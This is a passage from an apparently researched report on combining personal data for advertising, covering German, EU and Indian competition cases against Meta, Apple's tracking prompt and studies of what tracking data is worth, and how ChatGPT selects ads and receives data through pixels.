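Facebook could keep collecting data within each service, but it needed users' voluntary consent to add data from elsewhere to their Facebook accounts, and it couldn't exclude users who refused. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, called this "an internal divestiture of Facebook's data". Facebook didn't have to sell any of its services, as it would in an ordinary divestiture, but it had to keep their data separate unless the user consented. The authority didn't impose a fine. Wolters Kluwer's *Bundeskartellamt hits „don’t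 like“-button on Facebook* reports that the company had four months to propose a solution and twelve to stop combining data without consent.

### What the courts made of it

In *The Theory of Harm in the Bundeskartellamt's Facebook Decision*, Robertson (2019) expected "years of litigation", and the litigation lasted more than five years. In August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order, doubting that a dominant firm abuses its position whenever it breaks data protection law. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the suspension in June 2020 but relied less on the GDPR. It reasoned that some people want a network tailored with everything Facebook can learn about them, that others want one that uses only what they disclose on Facebook, and that Facebook had denied them the choice.

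The Düsseldorf court then sent questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them on 4 July 2023 in *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21). (Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta in 2021.) The Court of Justice accepted that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs that finding to establish an abuse. The authority has to consult the data protection regulators and can't contradict a decision they have already made. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish regulators in late 2018, and none had objected.

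The GDPR permits a company to use personal data only on certain grounds, and the court considered those Meta might rely on. One ground is that the company needs the data to perform a contract, but the use must be "objectively indispensable" to the service. The court said that personalised content is useful but that a social network can apparently work without it. Facebook also did not seem to need data from Instagram or WhatsApp, since people can use each service separately.

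A company may also rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data, as long as users' rights don't outweigh it. The court held that they do outweigh it for personalised advertising, because people can't reasonably expect a social network to use their data for such ads without their consent, even when the network is free. The ruling seems to go further than the German order, because the court's reasoning doesn't depend on whether the data came from outside Facebook.

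The remaining option was consent, and the court held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's request. But dominance counts against the company, which must prove that the consent was freely given. Users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without losing the whole service, and the company must offer those who refuse an equivalent version, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta later cited that phrase when it asked Europeans to accept personalised ads or pay. Data from outside Facebook should have a separate consent request.

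If the runner's visit to the clinic's website reveals something about his health, the GDPR's stricter rules on sensitive data also apply. He doesn't make that information public just by opening the page. When a company collects a batch of data without separating out the sensitive items, those rules cover the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive.

Truth on the Market's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case* (2023), published the same day as the judgment, warned that early reports had been confused, such as the suggestion that Facebook must now ask for consent to process data. The warning is partly fair, because the court was interpreting the law for a German court, which still had to apply it to the facts, and companies can process data for many purposes without consent. But the judgment left Meta very little besides consent to justify personalised advertising.

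### How the German case ended

The Düsseldorf court never ruled on Meta's appeal. Meta had been negotiating with the Bundeskartellamt throughout, and in June 2023 it introduced an accounts centre, a settings page where people can choose whether to use services such as Facebook and Instagram separately or with their data combined. This was one of several measures that Meta took or promised step by step, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024). The authority closed the case in October 2024. Meta withdrew its appeal, making the 2019 order final, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*.

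German users got a real choice more than eight years after the investigation began. The order didn't limit what Facebook could do with data from Facebook itself, and Meta can still combine everything for people who agree. The Bundeskartellamt judged that the accounts centre allowed a "largely free and informed choice" by the standards of 2019. It cautioned that newer laws, including the EU's Digital Markets Act, might require more, and that its assessment didn't readily apply to other choices companies offer users. A company that asks people to share their AI assistant chats therefore couldn't copy the design and assume it was lawful.

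### India: a five-year ban and its removal

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users they had to accept new terms to keep using the app. Thyagarajan explains in *WhatsApp tells Supreme Court it will implement CCI order* that the 2016 policy had let people opt out of sharing data with Facebook, but the new one made sharing mandatory.

The Competition Commission of India ruled against Meta in November 2024. JURIST's *Meta to appeal India penalty on WhatsApp privacy policy* (2024) reports that the regulator found WhatsApp's terms unfair to users and found that they made it harder for rivals to enter the market for online display ads. The regulator fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, which was less than Meta earned in an hour and a half that year. More seriously, it banned WhatsApp from sharing data with other Meta companies for advertising for five years. WhatsApp also had to let users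 opt out of data sharing for other purposes.

A ban of this kind protects even people who never open a settings page. Unlike the German order, it also prevents the sharing of people's data when they would have allowed it.

On the first appeal, in November 2025, the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal upheld the penalty but removed the ban. Accounts of its reasoning on advertising differ. Thyagarajan writes that the tribunal rejected the finding that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its advertising business, while The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* reports that it upheld a finding that the sharing had strengthened Meta's position in display advertising. Both may be right, since data sharing can strengthen a company in one market without amounting to that particular kind of abuse.

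The regulator had written its rules on user choice for purposes other than advertising, so removing the ban left advertising without such rules. In December 2025 the tribunal clarified that the rules covered advertising too, as the Indian law firm Fox Mandal explains. LexisNexis quotes the tribunal as saying that once people can opt in or out at any stage, "there is a removal of exploitation".

In India, the directions quoted in Verdictum's *Meta And WhatsApp Undertake Before Supreme Court To Comply* require an opt-out through a prominent notice in the app, and a settings tab where users can change their choice. Under an opt-out, Meta can combine a user's data until the user objects, whereas in Germany it needs the user's agreement first. Many people keep default settings, so the Indian remedy will probably leave more data combined than the German one, although *Meta, WhatsApp to Comply with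 Data Consent Rules by March 16* (2026) describes it as a rule of express consent.

Meta appealed to India's Supreme Court against the penalty, and the regulator appealed to have the ban restored. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, the judges said they would not allow the exploitation of Indian users' data (Onmanorama, 2026). Later that month, WhatsApp dropped its request to suspend the rules on user choice and promised to comply with them by 16 March. The court had apparently not ruled on either appeal by early December 2026. For now, Meta may use Indian WhatsApp data for advertising unless the user has opted out.

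### Facebook's defence

On the day of the German announcement, two of Facebook's lawyers and data protection managers set out its objections in *Why We Disagree With the Bundeskartellamt* (Cunnane and Shanbhag, 2019). They argued that the authority had underestimated Facebook's competition, misread its compliance with the GDPR, and undermined the system that keeps European data regulators' standards consistent. Facebook thought its compliance was a matter for the Irish regulator because its European headquarters were in Ireland (Simmons & Simmons, *German competition regulator restricts Facebook data use*). The Court of Justice largely rejected this argument by allowing competition authorities to apply the GDPR in consultation with the data regulators.

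Facebook also argued that combining data improves its products, and for some people it does. The runner may prefer an ad for a knee brace to one for a lawnmower, and someone who joins Instagram may be glad to find their Facebook friends there. But this is a reason to offer users the combination as an option, which the German order allowed. The Court of Justice accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the data covered so much of their lives.

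Security is a better argument for combining data. A company that can compare Instagram and Facebook accounts may catch a fraudster sooner if he has opened accounts on both, and he would not consent to the comparison. The court agreed that network security is a legitimate interest. It left the German judges to decide whether Facebook needed data from outside the network for that purpose, but they never ruled on it because Meta withdrew its appeal. Even if Meta needs the data for security, it can check two accounts for fraud without making the result available to its advertising system.

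### Is a loss of privacy a competition harm?

Some economists and competition lawyers objected to the German order without defending Facebook's terms. Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics subtitled his essay *Putting Privacy Before Competition*. *The Bundeskartellamt’s Facebook Decision* (2019), a post on the competition lawyers' blog Chillin'Competition, said the case was far-reaching in more than its remedy.

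The objection is partly that Facebook's dominance may not have caused the harm. Many small websites with no market power also have take-it-or-leave-it privacy terms, so Facebook might have imposed the same terms in a competitive market. If so, a data protection regulator should deal with the harm. A competition authority that punishes large companies for breaking any law at all is no longer enforcing competition law. The harm is also hard to measure. Officials can compare a monopolist's price with a competitive one, but people disagree about how much privacy is worth, and some would gladly trade it for a free service.

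Those who defend the order can answer that when a service is free, a company facing little competition can make it worse or demand more data instead of raising the price, which harms users much as a price increase would. Small websites may have equally bad terms, but their visitors can leave. The Federal Court of Justice's argument about choice also avoids most of the measurement problem, because nobody has to put a value on privacy to see that some users wanted a less personalised network and couldn't have one.

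This answer seems good enough for the harm to users, but the case for harm to rivals is weaker. When the Commission examined Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it considered the possibility that Facebook would combine the two services' data and expected advertisers to have other suppliers. The Bundeskartellamt took the opposite view five years later, but it did not estimate in its announcement how much the extra data increased Facebook's advertising income or reduced anyone else's.

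The Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR can be "a vital clue" that a dominant company is abusing its position, but a competition authority must still show that the company is dominant and examine the rest of the circumstances. Several large companies now compete to offer AI assistants. Under this reasoning, one without a dominant position could do everything that Facebook did in 2019 without abusing dominance, although data protection law would still apply to it.

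## Apple's tracking prompt: what personal data is worth to advertisers

The Bundeskartellamt objected to Facebook's combined profiles but did not say how much money the profiles earned. In April 2021, two years after the German order, Apple changed a rule on iPhones and iPads, which cut advertisers off from a lot of data on those devices. The change did not affect Android phones, and it helped economists estimate what such data is worth.

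Apple gives each device an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a number that apps from different companies can read. If a training app and a shoe shop's app read the same number, an advertising firm can infer that the same person probably uses both. Since a 2021 update, an app that wants the number must first show a prompt, called App Tracking Transparency (ATT), asking for permission to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, Apple withholds the number.

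Advertisers had also used the identifier to check whether their ads worked. *Revenue Attribution on iOS 14 using Conversion Values in F2P Games* (2021) explains this use for free games that sell extras. Suppose a woman taps an ad, installs a game and later spends $10 in it. If she allows tracking, the developer can credit the $10 to the ad. If she refuses, the developer loses that link and can't easily tell whether the ad was worth its price.

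Most people who see Apple's prompt refuse tracking. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives estimates that 11 to 15% agreed soon after the prompt launched and 38% in early 2026.

### What the loss did to ads and shops

In *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025) studied online shops that advertised on Meta, Google and TikTok. Their 2024 draft describes a sample of more than 4,200 shops. ATT hurt Meta's "conversion-optimised" ads most. Meta aims these ads at people who are likely to buy, whom it identifies partly from reports of earlier purchases, and many of those reports stopped. The study found that click-through rates on these ads fell by 37%.

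The shops moved some of their spending to Google, but this didn't make up for the loss. Shops that had depended heavily on Meta saw total revenue fall 8 to 40% relative to shops that had depended on it less, and small shops bore most of the loss. The range is wide because the estimates come from several methods (a working paper had given a single figure of 37%).

These figures compare one group of shops with another, so they can't show how much retailers lost as a whole. If a customer switched from a shop that relied on Meta to one that didn't, the gap between the two groups would widen even though total spending stayed the same.

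*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of data in a randomised experiment that included more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers measured how many extra customers the campaigns brought in, then estimated how many the same campaigns would have brought in if Meta had chosen the audience without off-site data, which comes from other companies' websites and apps.

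Wernerfelt and colleagues found that without data from outside Meta, the median cost of an extra customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. A shop with $1,000 to spend would get about 20 new customers instead of 26. Small advertisers would again lose the most. Meta kept its own data about users in both cases, so the result measures only what the outside data added. One of the four authors works at Meta, which has an interest in a high figure, but random assignment leaves less room for bias than in most of the other studies.

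### Why the older estimates disagree

Before ATT, researchers mostly compared the prices of ads shown to people advertisers could track and to people they couldn't. The studies' results differed widely.

*Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) analysed sales records from an ad exchange, where advertisers bid to show each ad. Ads shown to Americans who had opted out of personalised ads through AdChoices, an industry scheme, sold for 52% less than comparable ads shown to others, a loss of about $8.58 in ad spending per person who opted out. Only 0.23% of the ads went to people who had opted out. In early 2026, when apps had to ask iPhone users directly, about 60% refused tracking, so the refusal rate seems to depend heavily on whether people are asked.

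*Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) examines millions of ad sales at a large American media company. According to the marketing publication WARC, the data covered one week, and the company earned only about 4% more from an ad when the visitor's browser had a tracking cookie.

Google supports the higher figure. AdExchanger's *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue* reports that Google's study of removing cookies also found a 52% loss for publishers. Google cites another study that found losses of 37.5% to 66%, and attributes part of the difference from the 4% result to how Marotta and her colleagues did their analysis. Google earns money from tracking-based ads, so it isn't neutral, but its number agrees with an academic one.

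Some of the disagreement is about whose revenue a study counts. Several intermediaries take a cut of an advertiser's payment before it reaches the website. The digital rights group EFF cites a 2016 test in which Guardian staff bought ads in their own newspaper and as little as 30% of the money arrived. Without a cookie, advertisers also save the fees they would have paid intermediaries to sort people into audiences, so their spending can fall much further than the website's income. An integrated firm that runs its own ad auction has no outside intermediary to pay, so estimates of what advertisers spend are a better guide to its incentive than estimates of what a newspaper receives.

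The choice of comparison probably matters more. When Johnson and his colleagues collected their data, advertisers could still track nearly everyone. Someone selling luxury watches could skip the few people who had opted out and bid on the rest, which pushed down the price of reaching those few. If advertisers couldn't track anybody, they would have no better audience to move to, and prices might fall much less. People who opt out also tend to know more about technology than other people do. The researchers adjusted for differences in the websites the two groups visit, but the groups may differ in other ways that advertisers care about.

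Personal data can even lower the price of an ad, because very narrow targeting leaves only a few advertisers bidding for each person. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024) call this the competition effect in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*. The question about trail shoes in the first section had the same effect.

### An estimate from 2026

In *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied how ad prices change across the whole market when advertisers can no longer track some users. They looked at a different Apple rule, from September 2020, which blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. Their data came from a firm that manages ads for thousands of American websites, and included 100,000 randomly chosen ad showings from one day in each month between January 2020 and September 2021.

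Websites' revenue per ad on iPhones fell by an average of 1.2% relative to revenue per ad on Android phones, but had caught up by about June 2021. Revenue per ad on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people, rose by 3.7% for a time. The researchers suggest that advertisers could no longer identify wealthy iPhone owners on their phones, so they paid more to reach them on their computers. A simple comparison of tracked and untracked users doesn't account for this shift.

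The 1.2% is an average across websites, most of which the block hardly affected. Large websites lost considerably more. Kircher and colleagues also had no data on total revenue, only on revenue per ad. They think prices recovered partly because the industry developed other ways of tracking people, in which case the study is weak evidence of what advertisers would pay if they had no personal data.

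In earlier work, Kraft and colleagues estimated that ATT cut app developers' revenue per ad by 20%, while industry experiments on cookies found differences of 21% to 70%. None of the earlier studies followed prices for more than three months after a rule changed, which is too short to see advertisers adapt.

Free services can survive a loss of ad revenue. A four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, revised in July 2026, found that ATT made iPhone apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price, according to PPC Land. Kircher and colleagues cite other research that found no clear effect on app development. These findings weaken the argument that free apps need cross-company tracking to survive, though many apps may have found substitutes for it.

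The larger estimates are still relevant to a firm deciding by itself. If one assistant gives up personalised ads while its rivals keep them, advertisers can move their money to those rivals, just as they could avoid the people who used AdChoices. A law that stopped every assistant from personalising ads would leave advertisers no better place to spend. A firm may lose more by restraining itself than it would under a rule that also bound its competitors.

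### What the percentages mean in dollars

Suppose an operator earns $1 billion a year from contextual ads and is considering personalised ones. A 4% gain in revenue would bring in another $40 million a year.

If an ad without personal data sells for 52% less than a personalised one, the operator's $1 billion is 48% of what it could earn with personalised ads. Those ads would therefore bring in $1 billion ÷ 0.48, or about $2.08 billion. The gain is about $1.08 billion, 27 times the gain under the lower estimate.

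| Study | Result | Gain on $1 billion of contextual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues | 4% more with a cookie | $40 million |
| Kraft and colleagues | 20% less per ad after ATT | $250 million |
| Wernerfelt and colleagues | 31% higher cost per customer without off-site data | About $310 million |
| Johnson and colleagues | 52% less for users who opted out | About $1.08 billion |

The Wernerfelt row assumes that advertisers pay in proportion to the customers they get, which the study didn't test.

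In the first section, personalisation cost the invented assistant an expected $14 million and left it with 9.8 million users. If contextual ads earn $15 per user, personalisation has to raise that revenue by about 9.5% to break even. A 4% gain would bring in only an extra $5.9 million, so the assistant would do better not to use the data. Kraft's figure implies a gain of about $37 million, and Johnson's about $159 million. The decision therefore depends on which estimate is closest for an assistant.

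### Would an assistant gain as much?

These studies cover websites, apps and social networks, where the page often reveals little about what a person wants to buy. A shoe shop can't tell from an election article whether the man reading it wants shoes. If a cookie shows that he looked at running shoes yesterday, most of what the shop knows about him comes from that cookie.

An assistant starts with much more information. The marathon runner who asks which shoes to buy has already said what he wants. An advertiser who also knew about his salary and his marathon might show him a $250 pair instead of a $120 pair. That knowledge is worth something, but surely less than knowing that he wants shoes at all. Google's early search ads also relied on people saying what they wanted.

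However, many conversations have nothing to do with shopping. When the same man asks for help with a letter accepting a job, a contextual system may find little to sell him, while a personalised one can use stored data about the race to show him shoes. The operator then sells an ad it would not otherwise have sold, so its total gain from stored data could be large even if personalisation hardly changes the price of a shoe ad in a conversation about shoes.

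The operator also needs to show advertisers that their ads lead to sales. This feedback was part of what Meta lost in 2021, and advertisers need it for contextual ads as much as for personalised ones. An assistant that completes purchases itself, as Alexa+ can, gets the feedback directly.

So the gain is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top for shopping questions, and hard to guess for everything else. OpenAI and Microsoft could measure it by randomly assigning users to the contextual and personalised modes of ChatGPT and Copilot and comparing the results. The assignment would have to be random because people who turn personalisation off may differ from other users in the way AdChoices users did.

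### Why blocking outside tracking helps firms with their own data

ATT restricts combining data from different companies. A firm with plenty of data from its own services can still target ads without the identifier, but a small publisher that relied on outside data can't. Advertisers still want to reach likely buyers, so they are willing to pay more to the firms that can still find them. The temporary rise in desktop ad prices after the cookie block and the shops' move from Meta to Google both fit this pattern.

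Ad4Screen, an advertising firm, made the same complaint to France's competition authority and named Meta and Google as companies that could use their own data instead. Meta lost valuable reports from other companies' apps, as the fall in click-through rates shows, but it still knew a great deal about what people did on Facebook and Instagram. It could therefore lose ground to Google while gaining on small publishers.

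An AI assistant's operator doesn't need Apple's identifier to match an ad to a user's chats from last month, because users type the valuable information straight into its service. A privacy rule that restricted only sharing between companies would leave that data untouched and make similar data harder for other companies to get.

*Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, a policy paper based on Aridor and colleagues' results, warns that privacy measures designed by private firms can harm competition for this reason. The concern is greater when the firm that writes the rule also sells ads, as Apple does.

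### What European competition authorities objected to

Apple's own advertising doesn't use the IDFA. It draws on data from Apple's services, so Apple doesn't show the ATT prompt for it. When Apple wants consent, it uses a separate prompt. The Polish competition authority, UOKiK, noted that this prompt offered "Enable personalised advertising", while the one for other companies' apps offered "Ask the application not to track". UOKiK's president, Tomasz Chróstny, said that the practical effect was the same, since Apple and the other companies were all profiling users to choose their ads. He also said that nobody likes the idea of being tracked.

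France acted first, fining Apple €150 million in March 2025, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's method unnecessary and disproportionate. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy French data protection law, so publishers had to show their own as well. Users who agreed to tracking therefore had to do so twice, while a single refusal was enough. Apple asked only once for its own ads, and before iOS 15 it didn't ask at all. The French data protection regulator said that small changes to the prompt would have fixed the duplication without weakening users' protection. Apple appealed, and the court had not decided the merits as of April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

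The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple another €98.6 million that December, also because of the double request. The law firm Portolano Cavallo, in *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, summarises a further finding that Apple could collect more valuable data than other developers, which favoured its own ad business.

Apple replies that ATT gives users more protection than the law requires, and that its own ads don't combine data across companies. The second point is a real difference, because someone who trusts Apple with their purchase history hasn't agreed to let other companies share it. But Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* points out that Apple's App Store handles payments inside other companies' apps, so Apple's "own" data includes what people buy from those companies. A difference in how data is shared also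 doesn't justify giving Apple's own prompt a more inviting button.

The German authority took much the same view. It considered that Apple could set a high standard of privacy, but that the two prompts differed more than the two kinds of data processing could justify. Apple rejected this assessment but agreed to change the prompts, and in August 2026 the authority closed its case without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. PPC Land reports that Apple will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", and bring the wording and order of the choices closer to those in its own prompt. Publishers will get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and can combine Apple's request with the one that data protection law requires. Apple has until about mid-December 2026 to make these changes in Germany, and the commitments last for seven years. Poland accepted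 similar commitments in October, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's association, welcomed the finding that Apple's rules favoured its own ads, and said the finding gives companies a substantial basis for claiming damages. Mobile Dev Memo expects noticeably more people to accept tracking under the new wording. Andreas Mundt, the German authority's president, said that increasing acceptance was "expressly not our aim", and that people should be able to refuse tracking as freely as they can agree to it.

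## ChatGPT: advertising inside the assistant

OpenAI built its AI assistant before its ad business, unlike Google and Facebook. When it began selling ads in February 2026, hundreds of millions of people already used ChatGPT, but the company knew little about what they did on other websites and couldn't show an advertiser that an ad had led to a sale. It has since built much of the technology to do both. Because ChatGPT is an integrated assistant, OpenAI could do this without asking another company to change the assistant.

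### From "last resort" to 89 countries

At a Harvard event in May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" and said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". That December, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads, then clarified that it had no active plans to pursue them. A year later, Google said much the same about its plans for ads in Gemini.

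OpenAI probably changed its position mainly because of its costs. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the company expects to burn through $115 billion over five years. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products and had once run the Facebook app, announced the plan to show ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans still had no ads.

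ChatGPT ads expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in April, and to five more countries, including the UK and Japan, by August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) then announced an expansion to 31 European countries.

| 2026 | Where ads ran | Advertisers | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | United States | Several hundred | About $100 million |
| Late August | More than 40 countries | About 20,000 | $1 billion |
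| 21 October | 89 countries | More than 100,000 | Not given |
| Before the holiday season | 89 countries | Not given | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday | 89 countries | Not given | $3 billion |

The March figures come from The Keyword, a marketing news site. OpenAI announced its first billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and the October expansion in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 countries, but adding 26 to its September figure of 63 makes 89.

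Friar announced the two latest revenue figures in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised figure scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. Shops spend heavily on ads around Cyber Monday, which fell on 30 November, so $3 billion probably overstates what ads normally bring in. Even at that rate, ads would bring in only about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026.

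### How the system picks an ad

Suppose the marathon runner, on the Free plan, asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system compares the topic and purpose of his conversation with what advertisers have supplied: the text of each ad, the page it leads to, "context hints" about suitable conversations, and any targeting choices. If several ads qualify, the system ranks them by a combination of factors, including relevance and the advertisers' bids. The winning ad appears in a labelled box below the answer. PPC Land identifies this process as an auction.

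At launch, OpenAI described the rule more simply, without mentioning bids. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that when several advertisers competed, OpenAI would first show the ad most relevant to the chat.

With personalisation on, the system can also use the runner's past chats, his saved memories and his reactions to earlier ads. Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it. If the runner turns it off, the system uses the current chat, his general location and his language.

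Even with ad personalisation off, ChatGPT may use its memory feature to mention the marathon in its answer, which is part of the current chat. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the extra signals it uses when personalisation is on, which implies that the ad system doesn't use such answers when it is off. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it separates them from the rest of the conversation.

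OpenAI doesn't yet offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or in Switzerland. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that users there will be able to opt in before personalised ads begin. Until then, their ads are contextual, chosen by current topic, rough location and device type. In the United States, personalisation is on unless the user turns it off. OpenAI hasn't given a reason for the difference in its announcements, but the 2023 ruling that left Meta little besides consent to justify personalised ads is probably a large part of the reason.

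### Who and what the ads leave out

OpenAI doesn't show ads in accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts using the age on the account and a model that estimates age from signals such as when a person uses ChatGPT and what they generally talk about. Estimating age this way is itself profiling, though most parents would presumably accept its purpose.

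The February test covered only logged-in users. By May, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*, American advertisers could also reach logged-out users. OpenAI keeps those ads suitable for all audiences, presumably because it often can't tell viewers' ages. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in may therefore see ads, even though OpenAI still excludes minors' accounts from advertising.

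ChatGPT also doesn't show ads in chats about personal health, mental health or politics, or in Temporary Chats, which it keeps out of its memory. The rule on sensitive topics covers where an ad appears, but doesn't settle whether a chat about an injured knee on Monday can influence an ad in a chat about holidays on Friday. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) comes closest to answering this, with a general statement that the company doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, but it is unclear whether an injured knee counts as sensitive data.

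### Why the system needs to know who bought

OpenAI first charged advertisers for showing their ads. On 21 April 2026 it began selling ads by the click, and by August an advertiser could ask the system to aim for purchases. By the end of that month, most campaigns were based on clicks or outcomes.

How an advertiser pays affects how much data OpenAI needs. If a shoe shop pays for views, OpenAI can count them itself. If the shop wants purchases, OpenAI has to know who bought shoes after seeing the ad. Those purchases happen on the shop's website, so OpenAI needs shops to send it the kind of reports Meta lost in 2021.

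The day after the April change, John Battelle, a writer on the internet business, argued in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026) that marketers could now compare OpenAI's ads directly with Google's and Meta's. If OpenAI's ads performed worse, he predicted, the company would have to modify its products until the ads did better. He cited its ambition to earn about $100 billion a year from ads within four years. The title is inaccurate, because OpenAI sells ad space beside conversations rather than the conversations themselves. His prediction had come true for the ad tools by August, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's answers to make ads perform better.

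### The promises about answers and attention

OpenAI published five principles in January. One of them, that advertising supports the company's mission, is a statement of purpose. The other four amount to promises:

- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and they will always have a way to avoid ads.
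- OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI words its promise of independent answers as it did in January. It adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't shape or rank answers, and that by default ChatGPT has no access to the ad beside its reply. The labels are easy to check, but, as Zoltan notes, the other claims are not. According to NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, users would need access to the training data or the fine-tuning process to find out whether OpenAI had nudged answers towards a product.

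An outsider could ask the same shopping questions on the Free plan and on Plus, which has no ads. If the free answers favoured advertisers more, that would be evidence that advertising influenced them. But if OpenAI had trained the preference into a model that both plans use, the two sets of answers would show no difference. Running ads on separate systems wouldn't rule this out, because the training would happen beforehand. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has trained a model this way.

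The promise about time spent has a similar problem. It is also narrow, because a company can avoid optimising for minutes while trying hard to increase the number of people who return each day.

### Data that leaves OpenAI

OpenAI's June 2025 privacy policy was still in force when the company announced its advertising principles. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* quotes the policy's statement that OpenAI did not "sell" personal data, "share" it for advertising based on activity across different sites, or process it for "targeted advertising". The terms are in quotation marks because American state laws define them.

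Only the statement about selling remained in the version of 18 May 2026. OpenAI now shares limited data with selected marketing partners, partly through cookies, to promote its own products on other companies' sites. For example, someone on the Free plan might see an ad for ChatGPT Plus on a news site. OpenAI acknowledges that some state laws call this targeted advertising, and users can opt out.

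A spokesperson told Adweek that OpenAI doesn't share conversations with these partners but may share "limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs or device IDs". EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*, which repeats this statement, calls the change a departure from OpenAI's January promise never to sell users' data to advertisers. That seems too strong, since the article accepts that the new policy doesn't authorise sales. The promise still holds as worded. But OpenAI did abandon a stricter commitment in its 2025 policy by replacing the text, as Google did with its DoubleClick promise.

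It is hard to say whether ChatGPT conversations stay private from advertisers. OpenAI says that advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks, unless a user chooses to message one through an ad. No test has shown chats going to advertisers. However, an advertiser may be able to infer a conversation's topic from a click. If a shop buys a particular ad only for conversations about marathon training, it can guess that someone who arrives from that ad was discussing the subject. This is compatible with OpenAI's privacy promise because the shop never sees the chat.

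### Data that comes in from other websites

Shops report purchases to OpenAI partly through a pixel, a small piece of code that they put on their own web pages. In September 2026 a security researcher who publishes as Buchodi traced how it works. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, describes a chain with three links:

1. While a person uses ChatGPT, their browser generates a random identifier. OpenAI's server issues a token, valid for 60 seconds, that ties the identifier to the person's account.
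2. OpenAI's ad system stores the identifier in the browser as a cookie.
3. When the person later opens a page with the pixel, the browser sends OpenAI the cookie and details of the page, such as a product they searched for or an article they are reading.

Buchodi reproduced this on a phone, recorded the traffic in two independent ways, and compared it with several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' pixels. The token also contained a record that the user had allowed analytics, so the link may depend on the user's cookie choices.

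Google waited eight years to link DoubleClick's records to people's accounts, whereas OpenAI links its cookie to an account when it creates the cookie. The test shows that OpenAI can connect the runner's visit to a shoe shop with his ChatGPT account, but not how much it uses that connection to choose ads rather than to count sales.

Some of the data is sensitive. In Zoltan's test of American telehealth sites, the pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. The site's owner put the pixel there, so OpenAI isn't solely responsible. But a rule that keeps ads out of health chats doesn't stop OpenAI from receiving health information through pixels on other sites.

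None of this breaks the January promises, which concern data going to advertisers. OpenAI also discloses in its privacy policy that advertisers and other data partners may send it information, including about purchases, which it uses to measure ads and make them more effective. Using this information probably makes commercial sense, since Wernerfelt and colleagues found that such data lowers the cost of winning customers on Meta, and a newcomer without it would have trouble competing.

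### Audiences built from emails and phone numbers

In October 2026 Joseph Cox, a journalist at the technology news site 404 Media, placed an ad on ChatGPT to see how the system worked. He found that advertisers can also use their own lists to target users by email address, phone number or a phone's advertising identifier (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*).

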